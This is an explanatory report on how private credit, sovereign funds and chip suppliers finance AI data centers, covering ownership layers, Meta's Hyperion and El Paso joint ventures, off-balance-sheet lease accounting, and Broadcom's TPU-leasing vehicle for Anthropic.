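# Who owns frontier AI compute when private credit and sovereign funds pay for the data centers

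## How data centers are financed and what it means to own compute

An AI data center is a building or campus that supplies electricity, cooling and network connections to very large numbers of specialised chips. Companies use these chips to train AI models and run them for users. In the industry, "compute" means the chips, networking and powered buildings together. The biggest buyers of compute are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and, in many counts, Oracle. Until about 2024, they paid for most AI data centers with cash from their other businesses. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, either belonged to a hyperscaler or mostly rented from one.

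Data center spending has since grown too large for firms to fund from operating cash flow alone. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin from January 2026, concluded that the investment ahead would push firms towards debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit. Private credit means loans from investment firms and insurers rather than from banks or the public bond market. Chip suppliers and sovereign funds (state-owned investment funds) have also begun providing money. Much of this money goes through a separate company that legally owns the data center, so the company whose name is on the gate may own neither the building nor the chips inside.

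### The layers of a data center

The bottom layer of AI compute is land with a power connection. Sites that already have permits and a finished link to the grid are scarce. The next layer is the building, which houses the chips and the networking that joins them. This hardware ages much faster than the building. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects a useful life of six years for its servers and seven to 40 years for its data centers. Above the hardware, a cloud service keeps the machines running and rents them out, and the model runs on top of that service.

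One company can own all of this, and Google comes close when it trains its Gemini models. At Lake Mariner, a site in New York State, almost every layer has a different owner. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes each company's role. The developer, TeraWulf, set up project companies that borrowed $3.2 billion and own the buildings. Fluidstack, a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI compute), rents the buildings for an initial ten years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity. Google, which wants its own chip designs in use, has promised to support the lease if Fluidstack stops paying, and received rights to TeraWulf shares in return. Another company owns the chips for Anthropic's new sites.

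Other combinations are common. Oracle leases its data centers and spends the "vast majority" of its capital budget on computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share-offering prospectus, which describes long leases on buildings, specialist contractors to run them, and some equipment that Anthropic buys itself.

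### Four questions about ownership

With the layers split like this, "who owns it?" is too vague to be much use. Four narrower questions have answers:

- Who holds title?
- Who decides what runs on the chips?
- Who takes control after a default?
- Who bears the loss?

Title is the legal right to sell an asset or pledge it to a lender. It carries little day-to-day power once the owner has signed a long lease, because the tenant chooses the workload. The tenant's choice also has limits. Cloud companies sell access to the labs' models to their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a lab may lack operational control over the chips that serve those customers, in which case it cannot simply move them to research.

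Loan documents and guarantees determine who takes control after a default and who bears the loss. If the tenant at Lake Mariner misses rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or it can fund a termination payment that goes towards the project's debt. Google could therefore end up deciding who uses the buildings, even though it doesn't own them or run anything in them. It may not absorb the whole loss, because its support has conditions and limits.

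### A $10 billion site from loan to repayment

Suppose a developer plans a data center, and a large AI company agrees to rent it for 15 years from completion. The land, buildings and grid connection will cost $10 billion, not including chips.

The developer first creates a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for this one transaction that holds only the land, the lease and the debt. If the site fails, the lenders can claim the SPV's assets but not the developer's other property. If the developer goes bankrupt over an unrelated project, its creditors cannot easily claim the site. Lending against a single project's income and assets in this way is called project finance.

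The developer and its partners put in $2 billion of equity. A sovereign fund might supply part of that, often as a limited partner, which invests in a fund but does not manage it. Lenders supply the other $8 billion in two layers, called tranches. The senior tranche is $7 billion at 6% interest, and the SPV must pay it first. The junior tranche is $1 billion at 9%, and the higher rate compensates its lenders for being paid second. A life insurer with decades of predictable pension payments might like the senior tranche, while a fund that promises its investors higher returns would consider the junior one.

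Lenders release the loan in stages during construction, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the collateral. The site earns no rent during this period, and the danger is that it will be left half-finished. Lenders therefore usually want someone to promise the money to complete it, as TeraWulf did at Lake Mariner.

Once the site opens, the tenant pays $1.1 billion a year, plus electricity and upkeep. The contract is take-or-pay, so the rent is due whether or not the tenant uses the space. A loan of L at interest rate r, repaid in n equal yearly instalments, costs L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) a year. That comes to $721 million for the senior tranche and $124 million for the junior one, a total of $845 million. The rent covers this 1.3 times. The remaining $255 million a year goes to the equity investors, a return of just under 13% on their $2 billion. After 15 years the debt is repaid and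 the SPV owns the buildings outright, though their value by then is uncertain.

The SPV has to keep its covenants, which are promises in the loan contract that give the lenders remedies if it breaks them. A typical covenant sets a minimum coverage ratio. If the minimum is 1.2, a fall in rent of about 8% would be enough to stop all payments to the equity investors and keep the cash in the SPV to protect the lenders. Other covenants bar the SPV from borrowing more, selling the site or rewriting the lease without the lenders' consent. A serious breach lets the lenders demand immediate repayment and, if the SPV cannot pay, seize the site.

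Suppose the tenant fails after five years, no other tenant takes its place, and the site sells for $4 billion. A supplier that profits from the tenant's business had given the senior lenders a backstop, a promise to cover up to $1 billion of any shortfall.

| Party | Position after five years | Receives | Ends up losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lenders | Owed $5.3 billion | $4 billion from the sale, $1 billion from the backstop | $0.3 billion |
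| Junior lenders | Owed $0.8 billion | Nothing | $0.8 billion |
| Supplier | Promised up to $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Equity investors | Put in $2 billion, have had $1.3 billion back | Nothing | $0.7 billion |

The lenders' losses and the supplier's payment depend on the resale price. At $6.1 billion or more, no lender would lose any principal and the supplier would pay nothing. A supplier would therefore want a step-in right, which lets it take over the lease itself. If it pays the rent and finds a use for the space, it may avoid a forced sale at a bad price, and the change of tenant would hardly affect the lenders.

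If a lease ends before the debt is due, somebody has to promise that the tenant will renew, that the building will still be worth an agreed sum (a residual value guarantee), or that new lenders will be available. Loans secured by chips have to be repaid sooner because chips lose value so quickly. Interest rates can be high even with a strong guarantor. Lake Mariner's debt carries a rate of 7.75%, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that investors still worry about construction delays and the exact terms of Google's support.

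### Leases that stay off the balance sheet

In the hypothetical deal, the tenant has borrowed nothing but has promised to pay $16.5 billion in rent. Under American accounting rules, a tenant discloses a lease only in the notes to its accounts until it gets the use of the property, so commitments described as "off balance sheet" are often leases that have not yet begun. When the lease begins, the tenant records a liability for the present value of the rent, which here is about $10.7 billion at a 6% discount rate.

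Some of these obligations can stay off the tenant's balance sheet for longer. A tenant counts only the years it has committed to or is reasonably certain to use, so a short lease with many renewal options looks much smaller than one long lease. Meta's initial lease at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, for instance, runs four years, with options to extend it to 20. The SPV's own debt also stays out of the tenant's accounts, unless the tenant both directs the activities that most affect the SPV's results and stands to take a significant share of its gains or losses.

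In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a March 2026 note, Bank for International Settlements economists Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov call such arrangements "shadow borrowing". They consider the obligations economically close to debt, and they worry that trouble in one vehicle could spread to banks and insurers because banks give the vehicles funding lines.

凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal found about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the notes to nine companies' accounts. Leases that had not yet begun made up $1.2 trillion, roughly four times the figure a year earlier, and Meta alone had $347 billion of them. Purchase commitments and similar obligations made up the other $1.9 trillion. Nikkei's total was much lower, at $1.65 trillion for five companies, compared with $1.35 trillion of reported debt, according to Telecompaper's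 *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*. By the end of October, the Saudi daily الاقتصادية put five companies' commitments above $3 trillion in *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but that total combines spending due soon with pledges lasting decades.

Some of the gap is real growth. Alphabet's purchase commitments alone rose from $811 billion at the end of June to $924 billion three months later. Some of it arises because Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count purchase commitments differently (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). A company that has promised to buy servers will get servers for its money, so it seems wrong to treat these trillions simply as hidden debt. The promise becomes a burden if the company can't find customers for the servers.

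### How much money, and whose

Capital spending is the most reliable figure because the companies publish it. In August, Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026) put Big Tech's combined capital spending for 2026 at more than $730 billion. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) added up the October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and got $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

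Higher totals mostly come from including more types of spending or more companies. A FactSet estimate near $800 billion includes finance leases (leases that accountants treat much like purchases) and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Klein arrives at $1 trillion by adding Oracle and SpaceX and annualizing third-quarter spending. All of these figures also include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and the rest includes spending on warehouses.

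The companies' own cash still pays for most of it. Over the twelve months to September, Fitzgerald's four companies had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of $62 billion, so together they could still cover the year's capital spending without borrowing. But that was down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. Free cash flow also has to cover dividends and share buybacks, and it excludes what an outside SPV spends on a building that one of these companies will rent in 2028.

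The most cited breakdown of who pays for data centers is a Morgan Stanley forecast from July 2025. The bank expected $2.9 trillion of spending through 2028, with about half coming from the big companies' cash flow. It expected private credit to supply $800 billion of the remaining $1.5 trillion, according to The Edge Singapore, and corporate debt to supply $200 billion, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. That leaves around $500 billion for other sources, including sovereign funds. The Bank of England later cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion over five years, again with about half from outside the companies and most of that from debt, Newswav reported. Morgan Stanley's total now looks low. Fitzgerald thinks four companies will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would bring their total to about $1.7 trillion in two years.

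Actual deals are smaller than the forecasts but still large. Meta's financing with the investment firm Blue Owl came to $27 billion of debt, a vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic has commitments of $34.5 billion, and five building projects for Anthropic, including Lake Mariner, raised $15.2 billion. In August the chip designer Nvidia signed memorandums with six financial firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, to raise over $500 billion from outside investors, with an option for Nvidia to backstop up to a quarter of it. The $500 billion is a target, and the memorandums are not loans. Companies are also selling shares. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports a $35 billion stock sale by Meta.

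Sovereign funds' holdings are the hardest to trace. When a state fund invests as a limited partner, its money tends to appear under the fund manager's name. Nvidia reports on "sovereign AI", which made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but that share doesn't measure what state funds own. The term covers projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, and Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of them.

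Adding the categories together would count a lot of money twice. The invented site's $8 billion of loans would appear in a tally of private credit, and its $16.5 billion of rent would appear in the tenant's lease commitments. If the lease counts as a finance lease, the site could appear again in the tenant's capital spending when it opens. Microsoft's actual spending guidance for 2026 seems to include capacity that others build, since the company cut it by $5 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries". Sources also label the same financing differently. World Finance describes Meta's $27 billion as private credit, while 凤凰网科技 writes of bondholders.

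Money also circulates between chip suppliers and their customers. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Nvidia has $102 billion of commitments to lease cloud and data center capacity, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds. Neoclouds buy Nvidia's chips, so a measure of demand that adds chip sales to lease commitments partly counts Nvidia's own money.

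### What the hyperscalers still own

The hyperscalers remain major owners of AI compute despite all this outside investment. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so their share grew while outside finance was arriving. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI processor. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone has around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed itself.

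The 71% figure depends on an informal definition of ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns compute to whoever controls it, and warns that a joint venture or SPV may hold part of what it lists under a technology company's name. Its examples are some xAI sites and Meta's Hyperion, but xAI is not one of the five hyperscalers and Hyperion had not yet opened. The hyperscalers therefore probably still held title to nearly all the chips they controlled at the end of 2025. The data don't show who owns the buildings, because they cover only chips, and a hyperscaler that fills a rented hall with its own servers counts as an owner.

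The estimate also stops before 2026, when several of the largest outside financings took place. Nvidia's results hint at the change since then. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, buyers other than hyperscalers accounted for $47.5 billion of its data center revenue, or 44%, up from about 31% a year earlier, based on the growth rates that Tunguz gives. These buyers include industrial and corporate customers as well as neoclouds and labs, and the figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Still, the hyperscalers' 71% share has probably slipped a little, though it would take years of sales at these proportions to make the hyperscalers minority owners.

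Compute use is distributed quite differently from ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap, so it is uncertain which used more. But OpenAI may well have been the largest user among the frontier labs, and it owned very little of the compute it used.

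## Meta's Hyperion campus, four-fifths owned by Blue Owl funds

Hyperion is a data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta manages the construction and will be the only tenant, but it owns only a fifth of the campus. Funds run by the private credit firm Blue Owl own the other four-fifths, and they borrowed most of the money for it.

### How the Blue Owl funds bought in

Meta (2025) announced the deal on October 21, when construction was already well underway. Meta and the Blue Owl funds formed a joint venture to develop and own the campus, which will cost about $27 billion. That sum covers the buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips. Each side committed to pay its share, which comes to about $21.6 billion for the Blue Owl funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.

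The deal had four main parts:

1. Beignet Investor, a special purpose vehicle, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to the bond manager PIMCO and other investors.
2. The Blue Owl funds paid about $7 billion in cash into the joint venture, and Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings.
3. The joint venture paid about $3 billion to Meta.
4. Meta agreed to lease the whole campus on completion and guaranteed part of its future value.

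*Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (Goldman, 2025) calls the bond sale the largest private debt offering ever. S&P, the only agency to rate the bonds, gave them an A+ because Meta stands behind the project. *Study: META & Blue Owl JV*, by the newsletter writer findvalue23, puts that one notch below S&P's rating for Meta itself. Even so, the bonds yielded 6.58%, close to what much riskier borrowers pay. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, and PIMCO reportedly bought $18 billion, according to Benzinga. The price soon rose to about 10% above face value, giving the buyers a paper gain of around $2.7 billion, so Beignet could probably have sold the bonds at a lower interest rate.

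Beignet is very likely the company through which the Blue Owl funds hold their share of the venture, although findvalue23 has Meta owning 20% of it. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* describes the bonds as financing Beignet's "partnership with Meta", which would be an odd phrase if Meta owned part of Beignet. And in a nearly identical deal that Meta made in July 2026, the company that issued the bonds held only the outside investors' 80%. According to findvalue23, the campus itself will belong to Laidley, a company further down the ownership chain.

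Reports of the equity in the deal disagree. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) puts it at about $2.5 billion, while the Blue Owl funds contributed $7 billion according to Meta's announcement. Both figures can be right, because the $2.5 billion is what equity investors put into the special purpose vehicle alongside the bonds, and the $7 billion is what the Blue Owl side first paid into the joint venture. If there was only $2.5 billion of equity, at least $4.5 billion of that payment must have come from the bonds. *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta*, a statement from Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, confirms that the funds borrowed part of their capital.

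The bonds and equity total nearly $30 billion, well above the Blue Owl funds' $21.6 billion share of the cost. Interest probably accounts for most of the difference. The bonds carry about $1.8 billion a year in interest, and Meta's leases don't begin until 2029, so Beignet needs roughly $6.5 billion to pay interest before it receives any rent.

Meta received the $3 billion payment because it had already spent more than its 20% share of the venture's capital. The Blue Owl funds' 80% share was $7 billion, so Meta's share had to be $1.75 billion. Meta must therefore have contributed land and buildings worth about $4.75 billion and taken $3 billion back. This is consistent with Meta's accounts, which value its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025.

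### Four-year leases and a guarantee

Meta's initial four-year leases, which it can extend to 20 years, commit it to $12.31 billion of rent, or about $3.1 billion a year, according to its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). findvalue23, drawing on S&P's analysis, describes two other terms that protect the bondholders during construction. Meta must cover any costs above 105% of the budget, and it must pay full rent even if the buildings are late, in exchange for credits that it gets back gradually.

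Four years of rent is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, so the bondholders would be badly exposed if Meta left in 2033. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee with a threshold of about $28 billion, which falls over time. The guarantee applies if Meta ends a lease or chooses not to renew it during the first 16 years, and if certain other conditions hold, which Meta does not specify. Meta then pays any amount by which the property's fair value at the time falls short of the threshold for that property.

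At Hyperion the guarantor is the tenant, Meta, which guarantees the building against the effects of Meta leaving. In some other deals the guarantor is a supplier, such as Google at Lake Mariner or the chip designer Broadcom in the vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic.

The guarantee's 16-year limit leaves bondholders with little or no gap in their protection. If Meta leaves at the end of year 16, the guarantee should still apply. If Meta instead renews for the last time, it owes rent until 2049, when the bonds mature.

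### If Meta leaves after four years

This hypothetical example treats the campus as a single property with a single lease and uses round numbers. Meta has paid $3 billion a year in rent for four years. Beignet still owes the bondholders $24 billion, and the guarantee threshold has fallen from $28 billion to $25 billion. Demand for compute has slumped, an appraiser values the campus at $15 billion, and Meta decides not to renew the lease.

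If Meta leaves after paying $12 billion in rent and owes another $10 billion under the guarantee, it takes its servers with it. The joint venture still owns the campus, with the Blue Owl side holding 80% and Meta 20%, because the guarantee payment doesn't buy Meta the property. The venture then has $10 billion in cash and empty buildings, and must find a new tenant or a buyer.

The table shows what happens if the venture sells, assuming the bondholders are paid before either owner. The second row is the case just described.

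| Appraised value | Sale price | Meta pays under the guarantee | Bondholders receive (of $24 billion) | Left for the two owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $15 billion | $11 billion | $10 billion | $21 billion | Nothing |

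If the appraisal is accurate, the bondholders are repaid in full, and Meta pays for any fall in value below the threshold. The bondholders lose money in the last row because the appraiser valued the campus too highly. Meta's payment depends on the fair value when Meta leaves, so it would owe nothing more if the campus later sold for less. The bondholders could also lose money if Meta successfully argued that one of the guarantee's other conditions had not been met.

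If Beignet then defaulted, the bondholders would presumably have a claim on its 80% stake. They could end up owning most of a data center without knowing how to run it.

Meta might well stay in the second case. Leaving would cost $10 billion at once, while renewing would cost $12 billion over four years and let Meta keep using the campus as the threshold fell further. In the first case, Meta could leave for free because the campus would be worth more than the threshold. Leaving therefore costs Meta more when other companies have less demand for the space.

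### What the 80% owner can decide

The Blue Owl funds will have little say over Hyperion while Meta occupies it. Meta manages construction and will manage the property and handle the venture's administration. As the only tenant, it also decides which servers go into the buildings and what runs on them. Meta's published terms give Blue Owl no vote on which AI models Meta trains there or how it deploys them.

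The funds have a claim to the venture's income, though most of their share will go to the bondholders first. Their main power is over what happens to the campus after Meta leaves. Meta states in its quarterly report that it lacks the power to direct "remarketing", which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Since the venture has only two owners, that power presumably rests with the Blue Owl side. It would first matter when the initial leases end in 2033, but might not until 2049 if Meta renews every time.

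### Why Meta leaves the debt off its balance sheet

Meta would have to consolidate the venture, reporting all its assets and debts as its own, if it both directed the venture's most important activities and bore a significant share of the risk.

Meta bears a large share of the venture's risk. At the end of March 2026, it put its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, made up of its $2.37 billion stake, $12.31 billion of initial rent, the $28 billion guarantee threshold and around $3.3 billion in expected construction payments. To approach that maximum, Meta would have to pay all the initial rent and then find that the campus was worthless. Even then, its loss would be smaller because the guarantee threshold would have fallen.

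The accounting therefore depends on who directs the most important activities. Meta argues that remarketing affects the venture's results most, and that Meta doesn't control it. The short leases make this argument possible. If Meta had signed for 20 years, nobody would need to look for another tenant until 2049. Building and running the campus would then probably matter most, and Meta is in charge of both.

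Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the argument but flagged it as a "critical audit matter", a label auditors must give to especially difficult judgments about important parts of the accounts. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a capital markets magazine, quotes EY's explanation that the audit was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required". The label doesn't qualify EY's approval, but the writer takes it as a sign of a close call and warns that another auditor might decide a similar case differently.

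Critics think the debt is in substance Meta's, even if accounting rules let the company keep it off its balance sheet. The same opinion piece questions how that can be when Meta has so much at risk. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) compares the arrangement to how companies moved risks off their balance sheets before the 2008 financial crisis.

The rating agency Moody's made a more specific objection in February 2026, that a four-year lease with a large guarantee can leave most of the obligation off a company's balance sheet. Companies can leave out a guarantee until a payment is probable, just as they can leave out uncertain lease renewals. David Gonzales of Moody's said that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction", according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals*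 (2026). Moody's said it might include such obligations when it calculates companies' debt. It counted $969 billion of lease commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, more than two-thirds of which were not yet on their balance sheets.

The size of the guarantee supports the critics' view. Its threshold starts slightly above the $27.3 billion of bonds, which suggests the parties set it to ensure bondholders are repaid.

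S&P disagreed. It acknowledged that a site this important to Meta would normally count as Meta's own obligation, but judged that the deal gave Meta enough freedom to leave. It also assigned no cost to the guarantee, because an outside appraisal had valued the campus well above the threshold. Beignet hired S&P to assess the deal, which is a reason for some caution, though issuers usually pay for their own ratings.

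Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, also defended these partnerships as flexible. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), she told analysts that the company could reconsider its needs every four years and that the value of its backstop falls over time. She was confident that Meta would use the compute it was building for 2026 and 2027 but less sure about 2028 and beyond, the period in which Hyperion's leases start (2029).

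Meta pays for that flexibility through its rent, which has to cover Beignet's interest. findvalue23 compares the 6.58% on Beignet's debt with the 5.44% on Meta's own bonds due in 2053. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million in the first year. Some of that cost may pay for a real option to leave. But an analyst at a large bank told IFR that the technology companies "simply want" these costs off their balance sheets. IFR's opinion writer was more puzzled, since Meta did not seem to have enough debt to need to hide any.

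S&P's argument is weakest on the guarantee. The appraisal dates from a compute shortage. Meta is most likely to leave if that shortage turns into a glut, and the campus would then be worth much less. So even if a payment is unlikely today, it could be very large if a glut led Meta to leave. Meta's accounting may follow the rules, but the critics seem right that Meta carries most of the risk that Hyperion loses value.

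### The same deal in El Paso, at a higher price

Meta (2026) announced a venture with BlackRock on July 28 for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with the same 80/20 ownership split as Hyperion. Meta again manages construction and the property, and it will be the first and only tenant. In February, IFR's opinion writer had doubted that companies could reliably copy the Hyperion deal.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
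|---|---|---|
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Bonds | $27.3 billion, due 2049 | $12.55 billion, due 2048 |
| Yield at sale | 6.58% | 7.534% |
| Initial guarantee threshold | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
| Leases | Four years, renewable up to 20 | Four years, renewable up to 20 |
| Expected start | 2029 | 2028 |

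The El Paso threshold is also slightly higher than the amount of the bonds but lower than the cost of the campus. The first payments follow the same pattern. Meta contributed land and construction worth about $2.3 billion, BlackRock paid in about $4.9 billion, and Meta took back $1 billion to match the 80/20 ownership split.

Sopaipilla Investor, the company that holds BlackRock's 80%, issued the bonds. It repays the principal gradually, as in a project finance loan, and Meta's lease backs the debt, according to *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (Gambale and Barbuscia, 2026). Meta has committed to four years, with four options to extend, although *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Faces Higher Borrowing Costs* (Prior, 2026) describes the lease as a 20-year commitment with penalties for leaving early. The guarantee makes leaving so costly that a bondholder might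 reasonably think of the lease as a 20-year commitment too.

Investors were much less eager this time. They placed $20 billion of orders, 1.6 times the bonds on offer, while the average for bond sales in 2026 was closer to four times, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). The yield was nearly a percentage point higher than on Hyperion's bonds when they were sold, which adds about $120 million a year in interest on $12.55 billion.

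The yield on Hyperion's own debt, the Beignet bonds, had already risen by around half that increase. The El Paso bonds yielded only about 0.4 points more than the Beignet bonds were yielding in the market at the time, so Beignet's yield must have risen to roughly 7.1%. At that yield, the Beignet bonds were worth less than face value and had lost their early gains.

Weaker credit ratings don't seem to explain the change. The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* reports that the El Paso bonds had a preliminary A+ from S&P, the same as Hyperion's rating, and an expected AA- from Fitch, one notch higher. Technology companies had been selling so many bonds that investors were becoming reluctant to buy more, and Alphabet had just raised its spending plans again. Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) also points to the mismatch between short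 leases and long debt, but Hyperion had the same mismatch. The high yield eventually attracted buyers, and the El Paso bonds rose in early trading.

### Meta's other commitments

Hyperion's initial rent is a small part of what Meta has promised to pay. At the end of March 2026, Meta reported $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Hyperion's $12.31 billion would be about 7% of that. Meta had another $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contracts, mostly for servers, other infrastructure and cloud capacity from companies such as CoreWeave. It signed about $24 billion more in April. For comparison, its long-term debt was $58.75 billion.

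The Wall Street Journal later counted $347 billion of Meta leases that had not yet begun, nearly double the March figure. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports $454.52 billion of "AI commitments" as of the third quarter. That figure probably covers only Meta's other contracts, because including the leases would leave about $107 billion for them, less than half the March amount for those contracts. If so, Meta's leases and other contracts together come to around $800 billion.

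The guarantees are additional to that, because Meta would pay them only if it left a campus that had lost value. The thresholds for Hyperion and El Paso start at a combined $41 billion, about 70% of Meta's long-term debt in March. Meta has also promised to buy up to $14.72 billion of capacity from a cloud provider over five years, though that amount may fall if the provider finds other customers.

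## The vehicle that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic

Meta could itself guarantee Hyperion's value because lenders trust its credit. Anthropic had never issued a corporate bond when it arranged to lease more than a gigawatt of new chips in June 2026. Most of the money for the chips came with a promise from Broadcom, which helps Google design them.

### The June deal

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI processors. On June 9, Broadcom (2026) announced a financing platform called AI XPV with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The three companies want it to pay for more than 20 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. The first deal, worth about $35 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of capacity for Anthropic at sites linked to the neocloud Fluidstack.

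An SPV borrows the money, buys racks (cabinets of TPUs and networking equipment) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. The SPV holds title to the racks, and an Apollo unit owns the SPV. 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* reports that the unit, Atlas SP Partners, put in $0.8 billion of equity, about 2% of the total. Atlas has little to decide during the lease, because Anthropic chooses what runs on the racks and the rent goes to the lenders first. If the SPV still owns the racks after five years, Atlas would benefit from any value left in them.

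Accounts differ on who sells the racks. Cape Fear Advisors writes in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that the SPV pays Google, whereas Huxiu names Broadcom as the seller in *博通暴跌20%，市场在怕什么？* (2026). Both companies profit from TPUs, so either would have a reason to help Anthropic's lenders.

The SPV's money comes in four layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
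|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 notes (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes. Institutional investors bought the A2 notes, including Apollo's own insurance company, Athene, which sells retirement savings products. The junior lenders also received a discount, paying 98 to 99 cents for each dollar of debt, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. Epoch AI uses the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% to estimate what Broadcom's promise is worth. The gap is an upper bound because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders. On $24 billion, the promise is worth at most $660 million of interest a year.

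Apollo therefore owns the SPV through one subsidiary and lends to it through another. Communications Today reported that roughly half the debt went to other investors. Morgan Stanley advised Broadcom, arranged the deal and lent money to investors who took part.

The lenders release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Apollo (2026) calls this a "multi-year draw schedule". The lenders have to keep money available before it earns the full interest rate, and 张 reports that some investors turned the deal down for that reason. The schedule also depends on construction, since the leases can't start until the data centers are ready for the racks.

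Some bidders had to decide without seeing Anthropic's financial accounts. Lending billions of dollars on those terms would normally be reckless, but it makes more sense for the senior lenders, who could study decades of Broadcom's accounts instead.

### If Anthropic stops paying

In a quarterly report, Broadcom describes its promise as a backstop for a customer's lease obligations. Its exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as the customer pays, and can reach at most $29 billion. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The report doesn't name the customer, but Cape Fear Advisors identified it as Anthropic by matching the report with Broadcom's other filings and public announcements.

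In a simplified example, if the SPV has borrowed the full $34.5 billion, repays it in five equal yearly instalments, and pays 5.75% interest on all the senior debt, it needs about $8.2 billion a year from Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying after two years, the SPV still owes about $19 billion to the senior lenders and $3 billion to the junior lenders.

Broadcom acts next. If it has the racks sold, the money goes first to the senior lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed. Any money left from the sale goes to the junior lenders, then to Atlas.

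| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders get (of $19 billion) | Junior lenders get (of $3 billion) | Left for Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Nothing | $19 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| $20 billion | Nothing | $19 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $12 billion | $7 billion | $19 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $4 billion | $15 billion | $19 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

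Broadcom might prefer to take over the lease. It would then owe about $24.6 billion in rent over the remaining three years, but it could rent the racks to someone else. Ignoring interest, it would be better off doing this than selling the racks for $12 billion if the new customer paid more than about $5.9 billion a year. Broadcom also sells new AI chips, so it has a reason to avoid putting a gigawatt of used ones on the market.

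The junior lenders would much rather see Broadcom take over the lease, because the full rent covers their debt too, while a sale at $12 billion leaves them with nothing. But Broadcom appears to have the choice, and it has made them no promise. The senior lenders have less reason to care which option Broadcom chooses, as long as it pays.

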